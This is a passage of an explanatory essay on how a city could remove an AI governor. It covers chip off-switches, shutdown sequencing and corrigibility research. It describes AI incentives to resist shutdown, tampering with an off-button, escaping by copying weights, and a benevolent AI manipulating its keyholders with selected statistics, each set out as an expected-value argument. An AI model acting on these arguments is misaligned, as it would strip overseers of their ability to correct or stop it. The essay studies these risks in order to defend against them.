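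There is especially good evidence that data centres can keep running on backup power after losing their grid connection. Colgan and colleagues refer to two recent cases, and the American grid has had several. In July 2024, faults on a transmission line in the territory of PJM, a grid operator in the eastern United States, caused about 1,500 megawatts of demand to drop off the grid. The American Public Power Association reports that all of it came from data centres, and that the customers' own equipment had disconnected them. NERC's official review, *Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, found that they had switched to backup power.

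A bigger transfer followed on 22 July 2026, after a line failed in northern Virginia. Wharton (2026), in *Dominion Load Transfer Event*, put it at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest PJM had experienced. An engineer who designs such systems explains in Power Magazine that a switch inside the building operates within a fraction of one cycle of the alternating current, or less than a sixtieth of a second. Batteries then take over, the generators get a signal to start, and the facility "keeps computing".

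Nobody was trying to stop an AI on either day, but a utility that disconnected a data centre on purpose should expect the same result. Without fuel deliveries, the generators would run out, often after a day or two. American emergency orders can also move data centres onto their generators to relieve the grid, which would not stop the computers. Spotlight PA (2026) reported in July that the Energy Department had authorised this six times since May, but grid operators said they had not yet needed to do it.

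The city's own server is easier to shut down. In Hall's *What even is an AI kill switch?*, Michael Vermeer of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, calls a local cut-off "probably technically trivial", because someone can unplug a cable. An electrician can fit a switch that disconnects the grid supply and the batteries together. The city needs the operator's cooperation to shut down the machines in the supplier's data centre.

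### Off-switches inside the chips

A switch inside the chip would work even if officials could not find the building that housed it. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes chips that stop unless someone keeps renewing their permission to run. Petrie chose this design because an "off" signal can't reliably reach a chip in an unknown place with no internet connection.

Each chip would contain thousands of small circuits called security blocks. A block generates a random number, which the chip's owner passes to the authority that grants permission. The authority signs the number, as the city's keyholders sign an order, and returns it as a licence. The block checks the signature with a public key hardwired into the chip and then adds to its allowance. Each operation uses up part of the allowance. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops doing some simple but essential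 job, such as adding numbers or routing data. An old licence can't be reused because the random number is different each time.

To defeat Petrie's design, a thief would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. This reverses the usual situation in computer security, where an attacker usually needs to succeed only once. The blocks would take up little room. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 of them would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in Nvidia's H100 chip.

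The larger drawback is delay, because the blocks have to be built into new chips. Petrie's calculations assume each chip is used for five years, so even if every new chip had the blocks from tomorrow, machines without them could keep running AI systems for years.

The length of a licence also involves a trade-off. Mark Nitzberg of the University of California, Berkeley, suggests in Hall's article that chips might need a message every minute. That would stop an AI almost at once, but a two-minute network failure would also stop the city's dispatch. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, which leave time to repair the network but let a hostile AI run for days after the authority refuses to renew. The AI could stretch that time by doing less, because the allowance counts operations, not hours. But the allowance goes back to zero whenever a chip restarts, so someone who can briefly cut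 the power inside the building can end the AI's remaining time.

An adversary who steals the signing keys can issue unlimited licences, so the switch no longer works. Destroying every copy of the keys would permanently disable the chips, along with any hospital or water supply that depends on them. Petrie recommends requiring several independent parties to sign, using different keys for different batches of chips, and keeping backup keys in several places. These measures conflict to some extent, because every backup is another key to steal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that a misaligned AI might get into an off-switch and use it to shut down other AI systems.

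Petrie leaves open who should decide on licences. Whoever does could stop every AI governor that runs on such chips, good or bad, by issuing no new licences for a few days. This might be acceptable as a national defence against stolen chips or an escaped system, but it is too blunt a way for one city to remove one governor.

### Why shutdown follows a set order

Stopping a chip does it no physical damage, but abruptly stopping the equipment that an AI controls may be dangerous. Chemical plants have dealt with this problem for decades. A reactor may hold hot material under pressure, and cutting the power or closing the wrong valve can cause a runaway reaction or a toxic gas leak, so engineers plan the shutdown sequence in advance. Sensors and automatic valves bring the plant to a defined safe state when a reading crosses a limit, and many of these systems also do so if they lose power or their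 signal. Machinery standards distinguish between cutting power at once and bringing a machine to a controlled stop before cutting power.

The city's pumps present a similar danger. If the pumps on a long water main all stop at once, the moving water can send a pressure wave through the pipe and burst it. Large data centres can disturb the grid by disconnecting suddenly. PJM Inside Lines' *PJM, Dominion Review Large Load Transfer Event* reports that in July 2026, the first 2,970 megawatts to disconnect raised the voltage, and another 1,099 megawatts disconnected in response.

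Some activities already under way have to be allowed to finish. When the American aviation regulator grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019, it let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing. The city should likewise let an ambulance that is carrying a patient reach the hospital.

A system can also become dangerous after it has stopped. In July 2013 an engineer left a freight train loaded with crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, with too few hand brakes set to hold it. The train also relied on its air brakes, which needed a running locomotive. When the locomotive caught fire, firefighters shut off its fuel and electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. The air pressure slowly leaked, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people. Perez uses the case to show that the law must also cover how people secure a halted system.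 The city's AI might be compensating for a leaking valve every few minutes without anyone knowing, so before halting the AI, operators need to find out what it has been holding steady.

The shutdown equipment is also a target. In 2017, investigators found malicious software, later named Triton, in a Saudi petrochemical plant. Its makers had designed it to reprogram the plant's safety controllers, and investigators found it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. The city should keep its cut-off equipment on a network that the AI and its maintenance contractors cannot reach.

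### Six steps for the city

The city can write its own sequence of removal steps before the AI takes office. The keyholders' signed order withdraws the AI's legal authority, so the bank and the police no longer have to act on its instructions. Staff then revoke its credentials, take over the controls, halt the program, preserve the records and confirm that the program has stopped.

| Step | How it can fail | How the failure would show |
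|---|---|---|
| Withdraw legal authority | The bank never receives the order, or doubts that it is genuine | No signed receipt within ten minutes |
| Revoke credentials | The AI has an account that nobody listed, or a login session that outlasts its password | New payments or commands after the cut-off |
| Hand over controls | A manual panel is dead, or too few dispatchers arrive | Water pressure drifts, or calls go unanswered |
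| Halt the program | Recovery software restarts it on another machine | The supplier still receives requests from the city's account |
| Preserve records | A power cut erases the server's memory, or the AI has altered its logs | The logs don't match those of the bank and the hospitals |
| Confirm the halt | Staff trust a status screen that the AI can edit | Outside instruments still detect activity |

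Revoking the AI's credentials before handing over the controls works for payments, because the bank can lock the AI out immediately and the worst result is an invoice paid late. For the pumps, the two steps have to happen almost together. An operator should be at each panel when the AI's password stops working, and the pump's controller should hold a safe fixed dose until the operator takes over. Dispatchers should start answering new calls before the AI loses its link to the vehicles.

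This preparation could warn a hostile AI if operators go to the pumping stations only when someone is about to remove it. A city can remove most of that warning by running the same handover every month as a drill.

Staff should freeze the program before they switch off its server, because a frozen program keeps its memory, which investigators can then copy. But if the AI is still doing serious harm, stopping it matters more than making the copy. The bank can protect the city against instructions already sent by holding large payments for a day before they become final. Perez recommends such delays for irreversible actions.

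Staff should confirm the halt with evidence that the AI does not control. The bank can report attempted payments, the network company can check whether the server is still sending data, and staff can read the pump controllers' logs for new commands. The city can also leave the old passwords in place as decoys that no longer give access to anything. A later attempt to use one would mean that either a copy of the AI is still running or a person has its passwords. The checks should continue for at least one full payment cycle, because some scheduled tasks may not run until the end of the month.

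### How often a rarely used switch fails

A switch that nobody uses can break without anyone noticing, for example because a valve seizes, a password expires, or the supplier's emergency number changes. Suppose that hidden faults appear at a rate of *λ* a year, that tests are *T* years apart, and that each test finds any fault and staff repair it at once. A fault then stays hidden for half the time between tests on average, so the chance that the switch fails when someone needs it is roughly *λT*/2. If the chance of a fault is 10% a year, this is about 5% with yearly tests and about 0.4% with monthly tests.

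The city can add a second channel, meaning another complete way to halt the AI. In one channel, the bank and the pump controllers might cancel the AI's passwords. The other might be a hand-operated switch that disconnects its server. If the two develop faults independently and staff test both on the same day, the chance that both fail is about (*λT*)²/3.

The last column of this table assumes instead that one in ten faults disables both channels, perhaps because they share a phone network or a maintenance contractor.

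| Time between tests | One channel fails | Two independent channels both fail | Both fail, if one fault in ten is shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 38% | 18% | 20% |
| One year | 5.1% | 0.34% | 0.80% |
| One month | 0.44% | 0.003% | 0.05% |
| One week | 0.10% | 0.0001% | 0.01% |

With monthly tests, adding a fully independent second channel would make failure about 170 times less likely, but adding one that shares a tenth of its faults with the first would make failure only about ten times less likely. Nearly all the remaining failures come from the shared causes, so a third channel with the same weakness would add almost nothing. The city would do better to use different equipment, staff and companies for the two channels. Testing them six months apart also helps a little, lowering the chance of failure from 0.34% to 0.22% for two independent channels with yearly tests.

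These figures describe accidents, but the AI could also be the shared cause of several failures. Colgan and colleagues list four reasons why the earlier responses on their ladder might all fail: the developer won't act, the developer can't act, the AI has turned its own credentials and monitoring against its operators, or people cannot agree in time that they have lost control. They point out that a capable AI could bring about all four by deceiving or coercing the people involved. Multiplying the four probabilities as if they were independent would therefore greatly understate the danger. At least one of the city's channels should work without any computer the AI can reach.

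A test is also useful only if it covers the whole switch. Pressing the button with the pumps disconnected shows only that the button works. If a monthly test misses one kind of fault in five, the switch still has about a 10% chance of having an undetected fault after five years. The city should sometimes carry out the entire sequence on one real function, such as running the pumps by hand for a day.

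If each of the six steps fails 5% of the time, independently of the others, something goes wrong in about a quarter of removals. Monthly tests reduce this to less than 3%. Some of these failures matter little. For example, a forgotten password is harmless once staff have halted the program that uses it, but halting the program cannot make up for a missing dispatcher.

A second channel that can halt the AI by itself also adds another way to halt it by mistake. Chemical plants often reduce this problem by installing three sensors and shutting down when any two detect a danger. For the city, requiring a signed order on both channels is probably enough, as long as a person can check the signatures when the computers are down.

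### Copies that no switch reaches

A model is a file of weights, and anyone with the file and powerful enough computers can run it. A developer that has published the weights can withdraw its own service but not the copies others have downloaded. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* gives such a model as an example of how a global off-switch could become impossible.

The more organisations run copies of an AI, the less likely it is that every copy will be stopped, even if most people cooperate. If twenty companies each run one copy, and each independently has a 95% chance of stopping it when asked, the chance that all twenty stop is 36%. Containing the Conficker worm, a program that began copying itself between computers in November 2008, took a group of antivirus companies, internet providers and the organisations that manage domain names. Perez quotes a participant who said that the group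 could not force its members to do anything, because they would leave.

An agent that can copy itself is harder still to stop. Colgan and colleagues concede that cutting the power is unlikely to work if the agent can set itself up elsewhere before people detect it and issue an order. Vermeer told Hall that a global cut-off would be almost impossible, though he thought local measures could have dealt with the incidents seen so far. Vermeer has also explored the far more speculative idea of sending other AI agents to hunt down an escaped one. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes between incidents where regaining control would be extremely costly and those where it would be impossible. For the second kind, he recommends investing immediately in resilience, so that an uncontrolled AI has fewer systems to attack.

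The city can remove its governor without destroying every copy of it. A copy in another country has no authority over the city's residents, and without working passwords it cannot move money or open a valve. It may still contain details of weak points in the pump controls, or the name of an official who once took a bribe. After a removal for hostility or subversion, the city should replace every password the AI could have seen, including those of human staff, and repair any weakness the AI had found, according to its records.

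## Designing a governor that does not resist removal

The city's cut-offs, signed orders and manual controls work without the AI's cooperation, but they have much less to withstand if the AI does not oppose them. Researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down without resisting or manipulating them. In *Corrigibility* (2015), Nate Soares and colleagues also wanted such an AI to repair its safety measures when they break, and to preserve people's ability to shut it down as it develops. Perez judges that engineers have made real progress on preventing resistance but have no robust solution.

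### Why almost any goal is a reason to stay on

Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that even a robot built to play chess would resist being turned off unless its designers took special care. It would do so even if nobody had programmed it to fear death, because it can't win games while it is off. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes the same point by saying "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Nick Bostrom generalised the argument in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He expected many intelligent agents to try to stay in operation and keep their goals unchanged, because doing so would help them achieve a very wide range of goals.

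An AI governor that aims for a low average response time has a reason to resist removal, because it cannot lower that time once the council has removed it from office. It also has a reason to avoid retraining, since a version with a different aim would stop trying to lower response times. People might also deliberately give an AI a wish to survive. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) mentions people who would be glad to see AI replace humanity, and others who just want a more human-like companion.

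The philosopher Dmitri Gallow thinks the argument is weaker than its supporters believe. He finds that an agent with randomly selected desires would only lean towards protecting those desires and keeping its options open, and he gives no better than even odds that it would act to promote its own survival. Clark (2026) replies in *The Veto Variable* that early shutdown hinders any goal that takes time to achieve, however the agent acquired it. But Clark concedes that this shows only that the agent has some incentive to avoid shutdown, which may be too small to matter.

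Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, adds that an AI may have many goals at once, and that a goal of respecting people's wishes can outweigh the advantage of staying on. He focuses on shutdowns that would prevent a catastrophe, and points out that a catastrophe would ruin most goals anyone is likely to give an AI.

Formal results partly support Bostrom. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved in 2021 that in many environments where someone can shut an agent down, most possible goals favour keeping options open. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) objects that a fact about most possible goals is weak evidence of how an agent with one particular goal will behave. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar tried to narrow the range to goals that fit an agent's training. Thorstad replies that their model treats all such goals as equally likely, as if training taught an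 agent nothing about new situations. Someone who has learned not to steal goats will probably not steal an unattended pet snake either. Similarly, an AI that has obeyed a thousand stop orders in drills is more likely than not to obey the next one.

These objections are good reasons to doubt that resistance is inevitable. They are less reassuring about a governor than about most other software, because a governor's job has no natural end and nearly every measure of its success depends on its staying in office. Some AI models have resisted shutdown in laboratory experiments, but resistance is much rarer in more realistic tests. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) reports that seven models failed to comply with between 0.8% and 3.6% of requests, depending on the type of task.

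### The off-switch game

An AI might leave its off-switch alone because it expects people to use the switch well. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues worked out when this would happen. In their model, the AI tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure what that is. It can act without asking the person, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the person either allows the action or switches the AI off.

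Let *U* be the value of the action to the person, where switching off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth the average value, E[*U*]. A person who knows *U* and never makes a mistake allows the action only if *U* is positive, so waiting for the person to decide is worth E[max(*U*, 0)]. Waiting is never worth less than acting at once or switching off, and it is worth more than both whenever the action might turn out either good or bad.

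Suppose the city's AI plans to move two million from road repairs to policing, and the council's finance committee can refuse. The AI estimates a 70% chance that the transfer is worth 10 to the residents and a 30% chance that it is worth −20. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the committee always judges correctly, it allows the good transfer and blocks the bad one, so deferring to it has an expected value of 0.7 × 10 = 7.

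The AI gains from deferring because the committee's decision depends on whether the transfer is good. If the committee decided by coin toss, deferring would be worth only 0.5, and the AI would do better by acting.

Real committees fall somewhere in between. Suppose this one makes the wrong decision with chance *e*, whether the transfer is good or bad. Deferring is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 0.3 × 20 × *e* = 7 − 13*e*.

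This is more than 1 as long as *e* is below about 0.46, so the AI should defer even to a committee that is wrong four times in ten. But if the AI is 95% sure that the transfer is good, acting is worth 8.5 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10.5*e*. Deferring is then better only if the committee is wrong less than about 9.5% of the time.

| AI's confidence that the transfer is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect committee | Deferring wins if the committee's error rate is below |
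|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 80% | 4 | 8 | 33% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 99.9% | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

A confident governor therefore has less reason to defer, and one that is certain has no reason to defer to anyone who ever makes mistakes. Refusing to defer is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool and should not let the child switch it off.

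The paper's own version of the model assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. For example, the committee might wrongly block 27% of good transfers but wrongly allow only 12% of bad ones, which matter twice as much. An AI that is 70% sure a transfer is good would still defer to the committee, because deferring is worth 4.4 and acting on its own is worth 1. If it were 95% sure, it would act, because acting would be worth 8.5 and deferring 6.8.

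### When the AI is surer than it should be

If the AI's confidence is justified, acting without the committee is better for the residents on average. The danger is a governor that is more confident than it should be. Suppose it is 95% sure of its transfers, but only 80% of them are good, and the committee is wrong 20% of the time. The AI would calculate that it should act, but acting is actually worth 4 on average, while deferring would be worth 5.6. The city could test for overconfidence before it gives the AI any power, by having it predict how past transfers turned out and checking how often it was right when it was 95% sure.

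Experience can also lead a governor to stop asking for approval. If an AI that is 70% sure a transfer is right gets approval from a committee with a 10% error rate, its confidence should rise to about 95.5%. Deferring is then the better choice only if the committee's error rate is below 8.7%. So after one approval, the AI does better to make the next similar transfer without asking, if it assumes that nothing has changed. Over a few years, it could learn to bypass the committee on most routine matters, and it might not notice when residents' needs change.

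Making the AI artificially unsure would keep it asking humans, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) notes that a robot that is too uncertain is too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss in efficiency grows faster when the AI has more actions to choose from, which is a problem for a system that dispatches a fleet of ambulances.

The AI also has to keep track of how unsure it is. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) studies a system that learns what people value from the preferences they express. If those people sometimes make mistakes, the AI will leave its off switch alone only if it accounts for its own uncertainty instead of treating a single best guess as true.

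The way companies collect preferences can make people seem less reliable than they are. Annotators usually have to say which of two answers is better, even if they can't compare them. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) shows that annotators who can't compare the answers may choose differently each time, and that the AI will treat the inconsistency as error. A resident who can't say whether a new park is better than a faster fire engine would then seem to be a poor judge. A survey for training an AI governor should therefore let people answer that they can't compare the options.

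The game's reassuring result also assumes that the person knows as much as the AI about the action. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) drops this assumption and finds that even an AI helping a perfectly rational person sometimes does best to avoid shutdown. For example, the city's AI may have pressure readings that show a water main is about to burst, while the operator sees only an unexplained order to close it. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information does not always solve the problem and can make the AI defer less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also point out that if the AI can learn from other sources what people want, it may have a reason to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself.

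A more basic difficulty is that current AI models may not reason like the AI in the game. Clark argues that an AI has the relevant kind of uncertainty about its goal only if its designers have built that uncertainty into how it makes decisions, and that nothing in current training does this. A model can know that its goal came from fallible engineers without treating their objections as evidence that the goal is wrong.

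### Learners that ignore interruptions

*Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), by Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong, examines systems that learn by trial and error. Suppose such a system can run the city's pumps in two ways. The first saves 10 units of electricity, but half the time an operator steps in and it saves nothing. The second saves 6, and nobody interferes. If the system learns from what actually happens, it will estimate that the first method saves 5 on average and switch to the second, which means it has learned to avoid the operator.

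Some learning methods don't have this problem. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017) explains that a method called Q-learning is safely interruptible if the operator overrides the system's action, because it values each step by the best action that could follow, even if a different action does. It would still value the first method at 10. Sarsa, a similar method that learns from the action that really follows, is not safely interruptible. Policy gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models, are not safely interruptible either, though simple changes can sometimes fix this.

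The guarantee holds only in the long run. According to *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), a safely interruptible system eventually learns what would be best if nobody ever interrupted it again. It needs enough time without interruptions to do this, and the interruptions can become reliable only gradually. A city can't hold back emergency stops to meet these conditions. *Enter the Matrix* (2017) adds that the method works only if one of its settings changes slowly enough.

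*Enter the Matrix* instead suggests feeding the system false inputs once someone presses the button, so that it goes on believing it is acting in the world and earning rewards. This might work on a simple robot, but a governor that compared its inputs with the bank's records could discover the deception and would then have reason to distrust whatever its overseers told it.

Even perfect interruptibility would cover only what a system learns from being interrupted. An AI can learn from the city's ordinance that the council can remove it, even if no one has ever interrupted it.

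Soares and colleagues tried to make an AI indifferent to shutdown by adjusting its goal so that it would do equally well by its own standards whether or not anyone pressed its shutdown button. Such an AI has no reason to resist shutdown, but also no reason to protect the button. Clark reports that they proved it would not make even the smallest sacrifice to ensure that its successors could be shut down. This is another reason for people to choose the governor's successor themselves.

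### Preferences that ignore how long the AI runs

Elliott Thornley, a philosopher, showed in *The Shutdown Problem* (2024) how hard it is to make an AI both useful and willing to leave its off-switch alone. He considers an agent that can leave a shutdown button alone, try to stop people from pressing it, or try to get it pressed. Thorstad sets out the six assumptions behind the theorem:

- The agent's preference between two options does not depend on what else is available.
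- If it prefers A to B and B to C, it prefers A to C.
- It prefers a higher chance of a better outcome.
- It does not mind if chance shifts between outcomes that it ranks as equal.
- It plans by predicting its own later choices and working backwards.
- It does not care in itself whether it has tampered with the button, only about the results.

Under these assumptions, an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers what it expects to happen when the button stays unpressed, and will try to get it pressed if it prefers the opposite. Suppose an AI values another year in office at 100 and shutdown at 0, and there is a 20% chance that someone will press the button. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 80. If tampering would cut the chance to 5%, the expected value rises to 95, so the AI will tamper unless doing so loses it more than 15 in other ways. Thornley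 also shows that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often prefer one of the two outcomes.

Thorstad objects that the theorem leaves out what happens when people ask the AI to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. A request to shut down is evidence that carrying on could be disastrous, and an AI that respects people's wishes would care whether it had defied such a request. It would then no longer satisfy the last assumption. This is a good reply for an AI whose aims are mostly good, but it does not help with a dispatch system whose only goal is a low average response time, because ignoring the request does not set back that goal.

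Thornley's proposed solution is an AI with incomplete preferences, meaning it does not rank every pair of outcomes. It would have a preference between two courses of events only if both lasted equally long. Such a governor would rather save twenty lives than ten during a two-year term, but it would have no preference between a two-year term and a five-year term. This is different from ranking the two terms as equal. Someone who thinks two jobs are equally good will take whichever pays a dollar more, but this AI would still have no preference if the longer term came with extra achievements. It would therefore have no reason to give anything up for a longer term.

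Carissa Cullen and colleagues (2026) trained agents to behave like this in small grid worlds, where an agent moves between squares to collect coins and can press a button that makes the game longer. The agents learned to choose randomly between the short and long games and to collect nearly as many coins as possible in whichever they chose.

Thorstad's main objection is that an agent that chooses at random between a short game and a long one collects less than an ordinary agent. If the short game offers one coin and the long game ten, the ordinary agent plays the long game and gets ten, while the random one gets 5.5 on average. The loss has no upper limit, because the long game could contain any number of coins. Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness doesn't include this loss, because it compares each agent only with the best possible result for a game of the same length, though they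 acknowledge the difference.

Governing may be the best role in which to accept the drawbacks of an AI that doesn't care whether it keeps running. The city council decides how long the AI stays in office, so the city loses little if the AI has no preference. But people would have to maintain everything the AI depends on, since it might not report that its own server was overheating.

### Absolute priority for the stop command

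A designer could also make the AI place a very high value on obedience. If obeying a stop order is worth 1,000 and the AI adds this to the value of its other work, it will obey unless it believes that staying on is worth more than 1,000. An AI that runs ambulances for half a million people might well believe that, and a bigger number only raises the threshold at which it would disobey.

Benavoli and colleagues propose giving the stop command absolute priority instead. The AI would first compare its options by whether they obey the instruction, and consider its other work only to break a tie, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when the first letters match. No amount of good work could then make up for disobedience. The value the AI places on being off also has to depend on what people have said. If it valued being off unconditionally, it would switch itself off as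 soon as it started running.

This rule is simple to state, but Benavoli and colleagues admit that it is hard for an AI to learn from examples of people's preferences. If the AI is never quite certain that it will receive an order, anything that makes it even slightly more likely to obey would come before all its other work. For example, it might keep the radio channel clear for a possible stop order and leave the ambulances without instructions. The designers would need to decide what level of reliability is good enough, and below that level the priority would no longer be absolute.

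An AI that always obeys is also only as safe as the person giving the order. Critch and Krueger warn that if an AI running a city's electricity grid let one person shut it down, many people could suffer or die. The order might also be fake. Biyani and colleagues planted false stop requests in files that AI agents read while working, and gave the agents no way to check them. One model stopped for 26 of the 32 requests. In separate tests, the models generally obeyed genuine requests more often when they could check a digital signature. The city's AI should therefore give absolute priority only to an order signed by enough keyholders. It should obey by following the planned shutdown sequence, because an instant halt could burst a water main.

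### An AI whose main goal is its own shutdown

*Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) discusses how designers could keep an AI's goals from giving it a reason to avoid shutdown. They could make shutdown its main goal and useful work its second. They would also make shutdown hard to achieve, so that an AI of ordinary ability would fail to shut itself down and do its work instead. An AI much more capable than expected would succeed and switch itself off before it did any harm.

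Conitzer imagines two barriers, one inside the other, with an off-switch between them. The outer barrier is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, so that any ability that would worry people also lets the AI through to the switch. For example, the designers could create a public website that shuts the AI down if anyone visits it. An AI that gained free access to the internet, or learned to manipulate people into going online for it, could then immediately achieve its main goal of being shut down.

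He sketches a proof that this would prevent anyone from ever creating a dangerous AI, and acknowledges that it assumes a lot. The proof assumes that for every dangerous set of abilities, a weaker set is enough to get through the inner barrier, and that developers test an AI with abilities between the two before they build a dangerous one. It also assumes that the tested AI goes straight to the switch and that the developers then stop building stronger systems. If all four assumptions hold, developers always get a warning before they build a dangerous AI.

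The last assumption may be the hardest to meet, because a company whose expensive new model keeps switching itself off will be tempted to strengthen the inner barrier and try again. Conitzer also worries that the AI might waste time looking for a way out, or that people might come to depend on it for years before it found one. In the city, emergency dispatch could then stop without warning.

An AI governor designed to seek its own shutdown could govern badly on purpose, because the council removes governors that do. It could, for example, slow the ambulances until five keyholders voted to remove it. This design is therefore better suited to testing new models than to running a city, though a council might reasonably ask whether its supplier had used a similar design during development.

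### A benevolent governor and its overseers

All these designs try to stop an AI from resisting a shutdown. Clark discusses a governor that would never harm anyone and would obey a stop order, but makes such an order less likely. Clark uses "veto" broadly, for any power to change, suspend or end what an AI does. A veto's effectiveness depends on people's ability to use it, for instance whether the switch works, and on how likely they are to use it. A governor devoted to residents' welfare cannot pursue its goal by killing them, but that goal does not prevent it from making nine keyholders less inclined to vote for its removal.

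Suppose the residents' total welfare is 100 with the AI in office, of which the AI's work contributes 10. The AI thinks there is a 20% chance that the keyholders will remove it, so it expects to lose 2. It could try to reassure them by choosing which statistics they see. Say this costs 0.1 in effort and has a 50% chance of halving the risk of removal. There is also a 2% chance that somebody finds out and the keyholders remove the AI at once. Compared with doing nothing, the campaign is worth

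0.5 × 1 − 0.1 − 0.02 × (10 − 2) = 0.24.

So a benevolent AI has a reason to interfere with the keyholders. If the chance of discovery were above 5%, it would do better to leave them alone.

The campaign harms the keyholders, because they can no longer make up their own minds, but they are only nine of half a million residents. Even if manipulation destroyed everything of value in their lives, total welfare would fall by just 0.0018, less than a hundredth of what the AI expects to gain. About 1,200 people would have to hold the veto before that harm outweighed the gain. More generally, Clark argues that a goal that adds up everyone's welfare hardly protects the few people who oversee the AI on everyone's behalf.

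Earning people's trust also makes them less likely to use their veto. If the AI fixes the delays in the eastern district, the keyholders have less reason to remove it, even though nobody has manipulated them. Clark distinguishes earned trust from manipulation by whether people still have an accurate view of the AI and can still act on it. The keyholders behave the same way in both cases, so tests of obedience can't distinguish them. Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent that manipulated its operator into never requesting a shutdown would get a perfect score on their tests.

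#### What the argument assumes

The argument needs several assumptions. The AI must pursue its goal consistently enough to weigh every option on a single scale, which Thornley's AI with incomplete preferences would not do. Its goal must add up welfare person by person, without giving special weight to whoever is worst off. Manipulation must harm only the overseers. On the account of freedom that Sparrow uses, losing a working check on the AI makes every resident less free. If the AI's goal counted this as a loss of welfare, the campaign's harms would far outweigh its benefits. The campaign's benefits must also outweigh its other harms, and the AI must see no value in being corrected.

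Clark calls an AI "settled" if it believes that its overseers could teach it nothing about its goal and would catch none of its mistakes. Clark suspects that AI systems are settled by default, but concedes that present evidence suggests otherwise. A common training method consists largely of people pointing out an AI's errors, which could just as easily teach it that correction is useful.

Clark gave eight models a bare description of a settled agent that people can override and asked what followed, to test whether an AI could reach the argument's first step by itself. Six of the eight concluded in most of their answers that the agent would have a reason to make intervention less likely, whatever its goal. This shows that the reasoning is easy to find, but not that any of these models would act on it.

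#### An AI that values correction

Clark concedes that the argument fails for an AI that expects to benefit from correction. Suppose the city's AI believes that the keyholders and their auditors will catch its mistakes, and that these corrections are worth 1 to the residents. The campaign has a 50% chance of halving their willingness to intervene, which would lose half of the corrections. The expected loss is therefore 0.25, slightly more than the 0.24 the campaign gains, so the AI has a reason to leave the keyholders alone, however few they are. The off-switch game gives much the same reason for deferring to a committee, but in the city's case the AI can be certain of its goal, as long as it doubts its ability to pursue it.

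This protection weakens as the AI improves, because a governor that makes fewer mistakes gains less from people who catch them. It might accept correction for its first few years and start managing its overseers later. The council can slow this by keeping its auditors skilled enough to find errors the AI has missed, and by including those cases in the AI's training.

Other parts of Clark's calculation are easier for the city to change. It can raise the chance of discovery by giving keyholders information that the AI did not select, such as the hospitals' own arrival times. It can also make keyholders harder to influence by choosing some of them by lot from all residents only when a vote is due. The AI would not know in advance whom to reassure, and would have to mislead a large part of the city to be confident of the result.

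## Keeping people able and willing to use the power

People with the power to remove an AI may judge it accurately and still leave it in office, just as people sometimes fail to use much simpler switches. Perez found hundreds of incidents in which somebody had the ability and authority to stop a harmful AI system but didn't.

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 27 February 2026, Steven McCluskey fell at the bottom of an escalator at Davis station, near Boston. His shirt caught in the moving steps and tightened around his throat. A marked stop button that anyone may press was beside him. Elevator World's *Fatal MBTA Escalator Accident Back in the News Amid Probe* (2026) reports that about a dozen people walked past, two of whom briefly pulled at him before moving on. A transit employee stopped the escalator after more than twenty minutes, and McCluskey died ten days later.

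The transit authority then ran a campaign reminding riders to press the button. When the same escalator caught a woman's clothing in late July, somebody stopped it within about two minutes, and she escaped with a hand injury. WHDH's *New video shows escalator injury at Davis Square T station* (2026) reports that the rider just ahead of her pressed the button. In June, passers-by in neighbouring Cambridge had also stopped an escalator and freed someone, who was unhurt, according to the City of Cambridge's *Escalator Safety* (2026).

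These few incidents can't prove that the campaign worked. The rider in July was standing next to the victim, while the people who passed McCluskey were on a parallel staircase. But reminding people costs little. Washington's transit authority once avoided publicising its stop buttons for fear of pranksters, and ordered prominent signs only after a rider died in much the same way as McCluskey. The city would make the same mistake if, to avoid nuisance complaints, it didn't tell ambulance crews how to report the AI.

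### Why pilots land when they should climb

Professional training and a clear rule are not enough either. Airlines require pilots to break off a landing and climb away (a go-around) if the approach is unstable, for example because the aircraft is too fast or descending too steeply. Roughly 4% of approaches are unstable. *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (Blajev and Curtis, 2017), a report for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that pilots go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

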